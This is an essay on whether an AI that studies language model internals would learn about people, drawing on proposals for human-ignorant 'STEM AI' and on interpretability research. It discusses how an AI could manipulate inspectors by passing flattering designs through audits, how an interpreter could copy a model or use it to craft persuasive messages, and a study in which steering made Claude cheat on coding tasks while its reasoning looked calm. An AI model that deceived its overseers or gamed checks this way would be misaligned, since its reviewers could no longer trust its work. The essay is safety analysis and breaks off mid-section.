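# Whether studying language model internals teaches an AI interpreter about humans

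## The proposal to keep a scientific AI ignorant of people, and the problem language models pose for it

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building advanced AI systems that know a great deal about science and engineering but as little as possible about people. They reason that a system without a working understanding of human psychology would have difficulty deceiving or manipulating anyone. A human model is knowledge from which a system could predict what people think, want, approve of or do. A human-ignorant AI is one trained to have as little of a human model as possible.

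The proposal is difficult to apply to one scientific job, working out how language models operate. Researchers want help with this, but the models are trained on human writing, so an AI that studied their internals might learn something about the people who wrote it.

### Language models and how researchers study them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, mostly using text that people wrote. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick defines it in much the same way on Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of Why* (2025). The program splits text into words or parts of words and turns each piece into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers, each of which multiplies and adds them using other numbers called weights. The network then assigns a probability to every possible next piece. During training, the network processes real text, and an algorithm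 adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece more probable. (Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*(next piece | preceding text).) The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input.

Nobody writes a language model's weights by hand, so a finished model comes without an explanation of how it works. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compares this to growing a tomato, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how the plant works. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works from its weights and activations. An interpreter is an AI system that does this research on another model.

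Researchers usually explain a model's internals in terms of features. The activations at a given moment are a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey, defines features as directions in that space. Each represents one property of the input or the coming output, such as that the text is in French or that a rhyme is due.

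Single activations rarely correspond to single properties, so researchers train a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions. It approximates a list of activations *x* as a sum, *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a feature's fixed direction and each *f* is that feature's strength on the current input. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of *x* and penalises using many features at once, so only a few of the *f*s differ from zero. The result is a numbered list of unnamed directions. Someone must then examine the inputs on which a given feature is active and write a label, such as "flattery", that states what the feature refers to in the world.

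The method is far from settled. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular account of the field, describes how strategies that worked on artificially simple models failed on real language models, and how different teams mapping the same AI reported different results.

### Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people that later proposals rely on. Ramana Kumar was then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. They noticed that most practical safety work has an AI learn about people from their stated preferences, behaviour or approval. They point out that the AI then learns how people evaluate things with limited time and information, which can differ from what people would want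 on reflection.

Their first worry, which follows from that gap, is about audits. Suppose an AI designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its owners test it on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether the owners should build one of these designs depends on whether the AI models humans. If it does, its designs are shaped partly by what works for transit and partly by what looks good to the owners, who cannot easily tell the two influences apart. If the AI does not model humans, a design's looking good is better evidence that it is good.

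They express this as a conditional probability, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose half of a system's candidate designs are good, and that every good design passes inspection, as does one bad design in ten. Then 91% of the designs that pass are good. If knowledge of the inspectors raises the pass rate of bad designs to eight in ten, that share drops to 56%, even though the inspectors work just as hard. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares from past papers, where the higher the score, the less it reveals about the student's grasp of the material.

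Some of the problem remains even if the AI is kept ignorant of people. If its owners keep rejecting strange designs, debugging the system and trying again, they select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but think the pressure is weaker than in a system that optimises against a model of its judges.

A second group of reasons concerns bugs. A system built with mistakes will do something its designers did not intend, and Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that the unintended behaviour had no connection with human preferences. They describe three ways in which it could go wrong:

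- The system may end up with the wrong objective. An AI that pursues some abstract puzzle without limit is bad, but an AI that pursues human preferences with the sign reversed is worse.
- The system may manipulate people, hide its activity or break into secured systems. A good psychological model makes all of this easier, because it shows which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. In the space of possible designs, they write, human modelling lies "very close to human manipulation".
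- Outsiders may make threats. If a system cares about satisfying human values and encodes them accurately, someone who wants to steer the system can threaten those values.

Two further reasons depend on the chance that a model of a person becomes something like a person. The first is the risk of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime", the mistreatment of computations that can suffer, which might include a detailed enough simulation of a human. The second is the risk of creating unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that predicts people may develop parts that pursue goals of their own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only slightly to this second risk.

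They do not present the case as decisive, and they concede that human models are hard to avoid. A transit system is for people, so its specification contains information about them. Even a highly abstract task such as puzzle solving carries information about whoever designed the puzzles, so every task leaks "at least a little" information about people to a system meant to be ignorant of them. They also say that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. By that comparison, language models are among the systems most likely to develop human models.

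Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an older, related idea for an AI that understands material objects and technology very well but may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The proposal requires, among other things, a reliable way to tell whenever the AI tries to model a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans". The page does not mention language models, but their weights clearly fit that description. A commenter on the page thought the scheme improbable because it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for the sake of safety.

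### STEM AI and the job it seems able to do

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a training plan called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside that sandbox. Such a model could still be very useful, since protein folding and nanotechnology require no psychology, and it would be far less able to deceive its operators than a model with a detailed picture of human behaviour. However, Hubinger notes that a model that reasons only about its sandbox could build other models that reason about things outside it.

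Hubinger's main reservation is about alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He writes that STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals that cannot contribute to alignment, because its safety comes from not thinking about humans at all, including how to align AIs with them. A STEM AI might therefore speed up technology, including more powerful AI, without making the next AI any safer. Hubinger suggests using it for projects such as whole brain emulation, the reproduction of a human brain in software, though he doubts how far this would work. Such a project would also seem to require the AI to study people closely, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

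Interpretability seems to offer an answer to Hubinger's complaint. It is alignment work, since a developer who can read a model's internals has some chance of catching deception there. It also appears to be mathematics about a network, because the interpreter receives matrices of weights and lists of activations and has to say which function each part computes. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), for example, a component of a network may get the role of "indicator" or "aggregator", and someone who had never met a human being could understand either word. If all interpretability were like this, it would be the one kind of alignment work that a STEM AI's training allows it to do, and Hubinger's complaint would be much weaker.

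Much of the work of interpreting language models involves ideas about people. Jacob Steinhardt, who uses language models to explain other AI models, mentions in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that some systems also make a text more aggressive when a user asks them to make it more humorous. An AI interpreter looking for the cause inside the network would be tracing a connection between two ideas about human social life. It might trace the connection as pure arithmetic, without understanding what either idea refers to, or it might learn something about jokes and hostility.

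### The counter-argument in four premises

The case against letting a human-ignorant AI study language models can be set out in four steps:

1. Contents: language models hold much knowledge of people.
2. Uptake: an interpreter that studies a language model in depth acquires that knowledge.
3. Retention and use: the interpreter can keep what it acquires and apply it elsewhere.
4. Damage: if it does, the safety case for a human-ignorant AI fails.

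The argument as a whole appears to have no single published source, though each premise draws on published work.

The evidence for Contents comes from testing language models much as psychologists test people. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes how Michal Kosinski tested them for theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes or expects, using tests customised so that the models would not have seen them before. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, wants more rigorous testing before anyone credits the models with this ability. Harvard Magazine's *Studying ChatGPT Like a Psychologist* (2024) reports that language models make the same systematic errors as people when they rate how likely various combinations of events are. This similarity is weaker support than it may seem, because a system can make a human error without containing any knowledge that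 humans make it.

The best-known support for uptake is a remark by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher. Hubinger quotes it when he describes microscope AI, the proposal to learn about the world by inspecting what a predictive model has learned. Olah wrote that we learn about a network from pictures of its internals, and "just as much, perhaps more, about the data itself". For a language model, that data is mostly human writing.

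One sceptical answer comes from the dispute over Centaur, an AI model that predicts human behaviour better than conventional psychological models do. In an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, compares Centaur to a calculator. A calculator predicts what a gifted mathematician will answer, but studying it would teach someone little about how humans add. This objection is strong against anyone who hopes for a theory of the mind, but weaker here, because a manipulator needs only to predict what people will do. A human model in the relevant sense is whatever makes that prediction possible. The article also raises a more directly relevant doubt, that scientists may struggle to extract any insight from a network of Centaur's size.

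Whether an interpreter retains and uses what it learns about people depends partly on engineering. It would carry nothing forward if its weights never changed and its operators deleted its notes after each job. If it does retain something, Kumar and Garrabrant give a reason to expect the interpreter to use it. They argue that a system's behaviour depends in some way on its knowledge, and that mistakes in building the system shift that dependence away from what the designers intended. An interpreter could therefore apply what it learned about people even if nobody intended it to.

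The Damage premise must be that the leak of information about humans from language models is large enough, or of the right kind, to matter. It rests on the reasons that Kumar and Garrabrant give and Hubinger adopts. They admit that even abstract puzzles leak a little, so if any leak were fatal, the proposal would have failed before the interpreter studied a language model. Whether the leak from language models matters may differ between audits, manipulation and mind crime.

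The closest published argument, Paul Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, concerns a different danger. An AI trained to answer questions may learn to predict what a human would say, because that is easier than learning to answer honestly. Hiding facts about humans could make this prediction difficult. Christiano says moderate leakage might be fine but would make him quite uncomfortable. He also describes a version of the problem that hiding facts could not prevent, because the question-answering training already gives the AI enough information to infer how humans picture the world. More generally, he objects to "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. Studying language models raises much the same worry as training on question-answering, though Christiano does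 not make this comparison.

### Interpreters in 2026

No interpreter now in use could show whether studying a language model's internals teaches an interpreter about humans, because the AI interpreters of 2026 are themselves language models already trained on human text. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a controlling agent directs one component to extract sparse-autoencoder features from a model's activations and another to explain whichever feature the user picks. By default, the explaining component runs on the same language model as the controller. Using a language model makes sense because, as Steinhardt says, language models can explain things in terms that people understand.

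The human-ignorant interpreter is therefore hypothetical, and experience with existing interpreters is a poor guide to what it would learn. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* raises the concern that an agent studying a well-known circuit (a sub-network that produces one behaviour) may recall the published role of each component instead of working it out by experiment, in which case its score overstates its skill. The same problem applies to knowledge of people. A present-day interpreter that labels a feature "flattery" already had the word and the idea, so its success cannot show whether it would have learned them from the weights alone.

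## Why understanding a model could mean understanding its training data

Nobody has built a human-ignorant interpreter, so the uptake premise rests for now on arguments about what it takes to understand a network. The usual starting point is Olah's remark in *Visualizing Representations* (2015), an essay that maps networks' internals. Each dot on a map is a word or an article, and items that the network represents similarly lie close together. On one map, words formed regions for cities, food, feelings and relatives. Another map showed articles from English Wikipedia, and more of them concerned sport than Olah had expected. He was learning about text by using a method for inspecting networks, so he drew a comparison with a telescope, which astronomers use mainly to learn about stars.

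Later in the essay he makes a stronger claim, that "understanding your model has to imply understanding the data it works on". If he is right, it follows with little further argument that an AI interpreter learns about humans by studying a language model's internals.

### Microscope AI

The same thought lies behind microscope AI, an idea that came from Olah and researchers around him. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* gives Hubinger's version. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it only predicts and does not search for ways to reach a goal. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and people base their decisions on the findings, so the model itself never acts. Hubinger thinks this might suffice where people need to make a few high-quality decisions,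 such as those of a chief executive. He leaves open how much effort it would take to extract the knowledge.

Microscope AI is meant to transfer knowledge from training data, through a network, to whoever examines the network. If it works, the same transfer is a leak when the data is human writing and the examiner is an AI that is supposed to stay ignorant of people. But Hubinger has human examiners in mind, who already know what a relative or a feeling is, and such an AI may not.

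### What full understanding would require

Whether understanding a model implies understanding its data depends on how much understanding one asks for. Olah has offered three possible criteria for understanding a network fully, in a 2021 call for research proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy:

1. The interpreter has a theory of what every neuron or feature does, and can prove it layer by layer. If the theories for one layer are true, the weights must produce the features claimed for the next.
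2. The interpreter has a theory that explains every weight, and ideally could predict a weight before looking at it.
3. The interpreter can write the network's weights by hand, without consulting the original, simply because it understands how the network works.

The first criterion requires the least knowledge of the world. The proof starts from the input tokens (the words and parts of words that the model processes), and every later claim refers to earlier ones. For example, "this feature is active when any of these forty tokens occurred among the last ten" would be an adequate theory of a feature. An interpreter could in principle explain the whole network this way without learning what any of the tokens mean.

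Olah illustrates the second criterion with an image-recognition network. The weights connecting a wheel detector to a car detector must be positive at the bottom of the image and nowhere else, because cars have wheels at the bottom. This explanation relies on a fact about cars. In a language model, a comparable explanation might be that a "compliment" feature connects positively to a "thanks" feature because people tend to thank those who compliment them. A cautious interpreter could restate this as a fact about text, that tokens in one group tend to follow tokens in another. It would still have learned a regularity in the training data, which the first criterion did not require.

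In practice, an interpreter may have to learn what the neurons mean before studying the weights. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah divides reverse engineering into two steps, understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights between them, and argues that the weights make sense only after the first step is finished.

The third criterion is the strongest case for uptake. Olah requires that the handwritten copy come from understanding the model, not from memorising its weights. The copy would continue human text as well as the original does, so the interpreter's theory must contain whatever the original uses to predict people's writing. No existing method comes near this standard for a large language model. Still, the criterion suggests that uptake is a matter of degree. The closer an interpreter gets to being able to rebuild the model, the less of the model's knowledge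 its theory can leave out.

### The chain from people to the interpreter's notes

Information theory can make this more exact. People shape text, text shapes weights, and weights shape the interpreter's notes:

*P* (people) → *T* (text) → *W* (weights) → *N* (notes)

The entropy *H*(*X*) of an unknown *X* is, roughly, the number of yes-or-no answers needed on average to pin it down. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the number of those answers that *Y* makes unnecessary. The data-processing inequality, in the form that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give it, is that for any function *t*, *I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*). Computing on data cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Applied along the chain, this gives

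*I*(*P*; *N*) ≤ *I*(*P*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*P*; *T*).

However long the interpreter studies the weights, it cannot learn more about people from them than they contain, so it cannot use them to recover facts that training discarded.

That upper bound doesn't show that the notes contain any information about people, since notes with none would also satisfy it. Olah's third criterion gives a lower bound. Suppose the interpreter writes a new network *W*′ from its notes alone. This adds *W*′ to the end of the chain, so *I*(*P*; *W*′) ≤ *I*(*P*; *N*). If the new network contains as much information about people as the old one, the notes must contain at least that much.

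The ceiling on what an interpreter can learn about people holds only if it gets all its information about them from the weights. In practice, researchers usually run human text through a model to see when a feature is active, and they usually have a second language model write the labels. A catalogue of features made this way also contains knowledge from the sample texts and the labelling model. A developer who wanted to keep an interpreter ignorant about people would have to block both of these sources.

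### How much could pass through

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a language model can store. They trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on sequences of random tokens. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Their information content is also easy to calculate. Each token from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 tokens holds 704 bits. To estimate the amount stored, the experimenters subtracted the bits needed to encode the data with the trained model's help from the data's total information content. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of each weight, from 16 bits to 32, raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

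Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights, 400 times the size of the largest model in the experiment. If 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is an estimate and not a strict limit, because training may not find the best way to store the data. The strict limit is the size of the weights, which is 128 billion bits at 16 bits each.

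*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) lists a random sample of 25 feature descriptions from one small model, including "references to roofs or roofing materials" and "references to familial relationships and the emotions tied to them". The descriptions average 57 characters. At 8 bits per character, a catalogue of a million descriptions of that length would take up about 450 million bits, or 1.6% of what the 8-billion-weight model can store.

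The catalogue remains a small share of the total under other estimates of capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which makes the catalogue 2.8% of the total. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines these two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a fitted value of only about 0.8 bits for its own small networks, trained on random labels, which would make the catalogue 7%. The share depends more on the size of the catalogue. Grindrod mentions a set of 34 million features, and at the same average length their descriptions would fill 15 billion bits, about half of the 29 billion, though English text compresses well.

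The calculation also gives some idea of what kind of knowledge the weights contain. The 8-billion-weight model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has room for about one bit per 520 tokens and cannot have stored most of the text. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to learn general, reusable patterns. The researchers also predict that, for any model with more than about 100 training tokens per weight, a standard test of whether an average passage was in the training data does no better than chance. An interpreter would therefore find mainly regularities in how people write, and less about particular people. A manipulator can still use those regularities on strangers.

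### Why bits do not measure danger

A leak that is small when measured in bits could still be serious. The sentence "People rate a design higher if it comes with praise for them" takes fewer than 500 bits to write down, but in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit audit, a system that understood it could use it to get bad designs past the inspectors. A list of a million random passwords takes far more bits and would teach the system nothing about inspectors.

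Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between random and structural information in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A file of randomly generated access keys is full of information in Claude Shannon's standard sense, but a network trained on it learns almost nothing it can reuse. Their measure, epiplexity, counts only the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. They caution that it does not show whether that structure is relevant to any particular task. Even a perfect count of the structure in an interpreter's notes would therefore not show how much of it concerned people.

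Another drawback of Shannon's measure here is that it doesn't account for what an observer is able to compute. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By this measure, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but an observer who can't break the cipher learns nothing about the plans.

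They therefore define usable information relative to *V*, the set of prediction methods available to a given observer. Let *H*ᵥ(*Y*) be the lowest average of −log *p*(true outcome) that any method in *V* achieves without seeing *X*, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) the lowest average when the method can use *X*. The usable information is

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible method, this equals Shannon's mutual information. For a more limited observer, it can be much smaller, and processing *X* can raise it.

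An invented example shows how interpretability could make information usable. A language model reads descriptions of people who have received a request, and an observer must predict from the activations *X* whether each person agreed. Half of them did, so the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty per person. The observer can use only one number at a time, and no single activation helps predict the answer, so the usable information is zero. A sparse autoencoder then combines thousands of activations into one number, the strength of a feature, and a simple cut-off on that number gives the right answer 80% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits, so the usable information is now about 0.28 bits per person. The autoencoder didn't add this information, which was already spread across activations that the observer could not combine.

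Xu and colleagues say that usable information violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes this better, saying that processing creates no new information but makes existing information easier to use. For the uptake premise, this means that analysing a network isn't necessarily harmless just because it adds nothing to the weights. A language model's weights are a little like the encrypted messages, and reverse engineering is an attempt to decrypt them.

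However, the definition is based on the best method in *V*, whether or not the observer can find it. In the invented case, someone had to discover that a high feature strength goes with agreeing and a low one with refusing. Xu and colleagues estimate usable information from samples that include both *X* and the true outcome, but an AI that knows nothing about humans has no records of people agreeing or refusing. Their cipher example has the same problem, because decrypted messages are useful only to someone who can read the language.

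### Structure, function and reference

Such an AI could learn about the network's structure (which parts connect to which) and function (what a part does to the output), but it would lack reference (knowledge of what a part is about).

Some mechanisms can be explained completely without mentioning people. An induction head, for example, is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. Finzi and colleagues note that a model can reuse such circuits even on seemingly unrelated data.

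A feature that is active on flattery is harder to explain without mentioning people. An interpreter describing only the model's structure might record that feature 20,517 is active on tokens 9,046 and 30,772, is rarely active unless token 345 came shortly before, and feeds two particular features in the next layer. (These numbers are invented.) The record would not show that token 345 is "you" and the other two tokens are "brilliant" and "insightful".

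To learn what the feature does, the interpreter switches it off and watches the output. Tokens 9,046 and 30,772 become less likely, and a group of tokens that people use to disagree becomes more likely. In dialogues, the model's predictions for the other speaker's reply also change, and tokens such as "thanks" become less likely. The interpreter can now predict one group of tokens from another.

The interpreter needs reference to know that the feature responds to praise meant to please. It could then connect the feature with things outside the text, such as the inspectors in the transit audit, who might be kinder to a design if the accompanying report praised their judgement.

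In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) show how much a researcher can learn about a feature's structure and function without sample texts or written labels. A sparse-autoencoder feature reads one direction from the model's activations and writes another back. Liu and Deng compare the reading direction with the model's table of input tokens to find which tokens switch the feature on, and the writing direction with the table of output tokens to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. In two sizes of Gemma 2, a language model from Google, about a quarter of the features promoted a coherent cluster of tokens, although the share depends on where Liu and Deng set their cut-offs. They checked their predictions by switching features off. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, removing a feature with a coherent cluster changed the score of its main token more than removing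 a matched feature without one. They also found features that steer attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model draws on. An account based on token meanings would miss what these features do.

One of the coherent clusters consists of "trust", "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". An English speaker sees at once that this feature is about how people treat each other. Liu and Deng's criteria for coherence are similar spelling, closeness in the model's space and a concentrated effect on the output. An interpreter could apply all three without knowing what trust is.

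Olah's essay contains an even plainer example. He shows the map of words again with the words hidden. The dots haven't moved, but he calls the plot "essentially useless", good at best for concluding that the data is probably not random. Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion about features. He imagines printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild different words from the same strips, but the strips would reveal nothing about what the words mean. By the same reasoning, the fact that a set of features can rebuild a model's activations does not prove that the features are units of meaning. Grindrod grants that their apparent interpretability counts in favour of the idea. However, the interpretations come from human readers and language models, which have both already learned the words.

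These points count heavily against the idea that studying a network must bring knowledge of its subject matter, but they leave two gaps.

First, some kinds of manipulation may not require knowing what words refer to. A system that deals with people only through text could use the function-level knowledge directly. It would know that one group of tokens makes another group more likely in the reply, and it could send the first to get the second. It would need to realise that the tokens it receives come from the same kind of source as those in the model's training data, but that is much less than knowing what flattery is. The knowledge would be of little use to a system whose only outputs were engineering drawings.

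The second gap concerns meaning. Grindrod defends the holistic view that language models capture a word's meaning through its relations to other words. On this view, two models represent a word alike to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. He does not claim that the view is true of human language, and he acknowledges the objection that it leaves words unattached to the world. But if it is even partly true, an interpreter with a complete map of the relations would already have part of the meaning, and structure and reference would be harder to separate. There is experimental evidence on whether one can work out reference from relations alone in practice.

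### Three ways the interpreter could gain

All of this concerns an interpreter that learns by reading or writing an explanation. The interpreter could also copy a language model's abilities, or use the model as a tool, without understanding the model.

The interpreter can learn from an explanation only what it can understand, so the lack of reference is an obstacle. Explanations are the easiest of the three for people to supervise, because people can read the notes and remove labels such as "flattery" before the interpreter sees them.

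An interpreter could copy a language model without understanding it. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 32 gigabytes at full precision, and an interpreter that could modify itself might add the whole file, or a useful circuit from it, to its own network. Training could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Suppose developers reward the interpreter for predicting what a language model will output after they switch off a feature. The surest way to score well is to reproduce the language model's computation, so training would push the interpreter's weights in that direction. The interpreter could then predict human text even if none of its notes mentioned people. Keeping its weights fixed after training would not undo the copying.

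An interpreter would not learn about people just by using the language model as a tool. If it wanted a certain reply from a person, it could try thousands of messages on the model and send the one most likely to produce that reply. It would lose this ability as soon as it lost access to the model. Hubinger has a similar worry that a STEM AI might build other models to reason about matters outside its sandbox, but here the operators supply the other model.

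The operators could hardly avoid letting an interpreter run the model. Interpreters need to run a model to test their explanations, as Liu and Deng did when they switched features off. An interpreter that received only the weights could still run the model if it had enough computing power, because running it is just arithmetic on those weights. The operators could prevent this by showing the interpreter one part of the network at a time, but that would make it much harder for the interpreter to meet any of Olah's three criteria.

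## What language models have been observed to contain about people

An interpreter can learn from a language model only what the model contains. Psychological tests of what models write don't show what an interpreter would find in the weights and activations, so researchers have also studied those directly.

A language model may have three kinds of knowledge about people. It may contain facts about them, such as that an eviction notice frightens most people who receive one. It may be able to predict what people will believe or choose. It may also be able to influence them by finding words that change a belief or a choice. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a novelist may know a great deal about grief but be unable to persuade someone to buy a car. The worry that an AI could manipulate people is most directly about influence.

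Researchers commonly locate knowledge in a model in two ways. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. If the probe works, the information is present, though the model may never use it. They can also steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs and seeing how its output changes. Steering gives better evidence that the direction affects what the model does.

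### Emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

What people write next often depends on how they feel. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each emotion. The model wrote twelve stories per word on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in total.

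They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the fiftieth token of each story, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion *e* is

*v*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *m*,

where *m*ₑ is the average of the activations over the stories about *e*, and *m* is the average across all the emotions. Subtracting *m* removes what the stories have in common simply because they are stories. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text, since these sometimes disturbed the measurements.

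The vectors became more active on passages that matched their emotions in a large collection of other documents. They also made related words more likely in the output, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector. The researchers then wrote a message in which a user reports taking some Tylenol, and changed only the amount. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. Detecting emotional words could not produce this result, because only the number changed. The model had to combine the number with something it had learned about overdoses.

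Sofroniew and colleagues next compared the vectors with the model's preferences. They asked the model to choose between 64 activities, presented in all 4,032 ordered pairs. From its choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

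They then steered the model with 35 of the vectors while it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the original correlation (*r* = 0.85). Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a similar effect in coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly. Steering towards "desperate" made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm.

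Steering shows that the vectors affect what the model does, but not that they are accurate about people. The second part of the study provides better evidence of their accuracy. It used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The main direction among the emotion vectors accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene states from aroused ones such as anger. An earlier study had collected human ratings of how pleasant and how arousing 45 of the emotions are. The main direction correlated with the pleasantness ratings at 0.81, and the second with the arousal ratings at 0.66.

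Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement very surprising. They expect that a much simpler model of word meanings, applied to the same stories or even to the emotion words alone, might give a similar one. If so, the arrangement is better evidence of how people use emotion words than of any deep psychology in Claude. That usage is still a fact about people, and the model seems to have learned it from them. According to Anthropic, the vectors come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict mostly human text, and later training changes how readily they activate.

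This is strong evidence that the model contains facts about emotions, but people supplied the list of 171 words. Each vector therefore had a label before anyone calculated it, and the procedure could not have found an emotion missing from the list. People also supplied the ratings used to interpret the two main directions. An interpreter that knew nothing about humans would have neither the list nor the ratings. It might find similar directions with a sparse autoencoder, but it would still have to work out what they represented.

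### Characters and personality traits

Researchers have found directions for personality in much the same way. Chen and colleagues build "persona vectors" from plain-language descriptions of traits, a method described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). An automatic procedure produces two contrasting groups of responses for each trait, and the vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Later researchers built ten such vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and found that adding vectors combines the traits.

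Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, look for the same five traits among sparse-autoencoder features, which are closer to what an interpreter would work with. They had a model with 8 billion weights write 12,000 Facebook-style status updates that expressed the traits at different strengths. Their method again starts from psychologists' categories. For each trait, it ranks the features by how much they differ between high and low expression, then strengthens some and weakens others.

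Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters in three language models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including "consultant", "narcissist" and "ghost". Each model answered 240 questions in each role under each of five instructions. The researchers dropped answers that another language model judged out of character, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

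Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The main dimension ran from bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures to evaluators and consultants, who resemble the helpful assistant that developers train chat models to play. It ordered the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. When the researchers steered the models slightly away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more readily.

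Gemma 2 27B also has a base version, which lacks the training that makes it a chat assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's answers through the base version and found nearly the same dimensions. They infer that models probably inherit these distinctions from the text they first learn to predict. This fits the contents premise well, although the inherited knowledge is about characters as they appear in writing, including ghosts.

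### The model's picture of its user

A chat model might also form a picture of the particular person it is talking to, which would be more useful to a manipulator than general facts about types of people. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) tested for this in LLaMa2Chat-13B by training probes for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It used synthetic conversations, with 4,000 for age, 2,400 for gender, 4,500 for education and 3,000 for socioeconomic status.

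Probes like these can succeed by learning an association that the language model itself may never have made. Suppose the young users in the training conversations often mention homework. The activations encode that the word has occurred, and the probe learns from the age labels that homework goes with youth. It can then use mentions of homework to guess ages correctly.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to check. A probe's score should be compared with a floor, which is how well some simple part of the input predicts the answer, and with a ceiling, which is how well the whole input can predict it. The share of the available room that the probe recovers is

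*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

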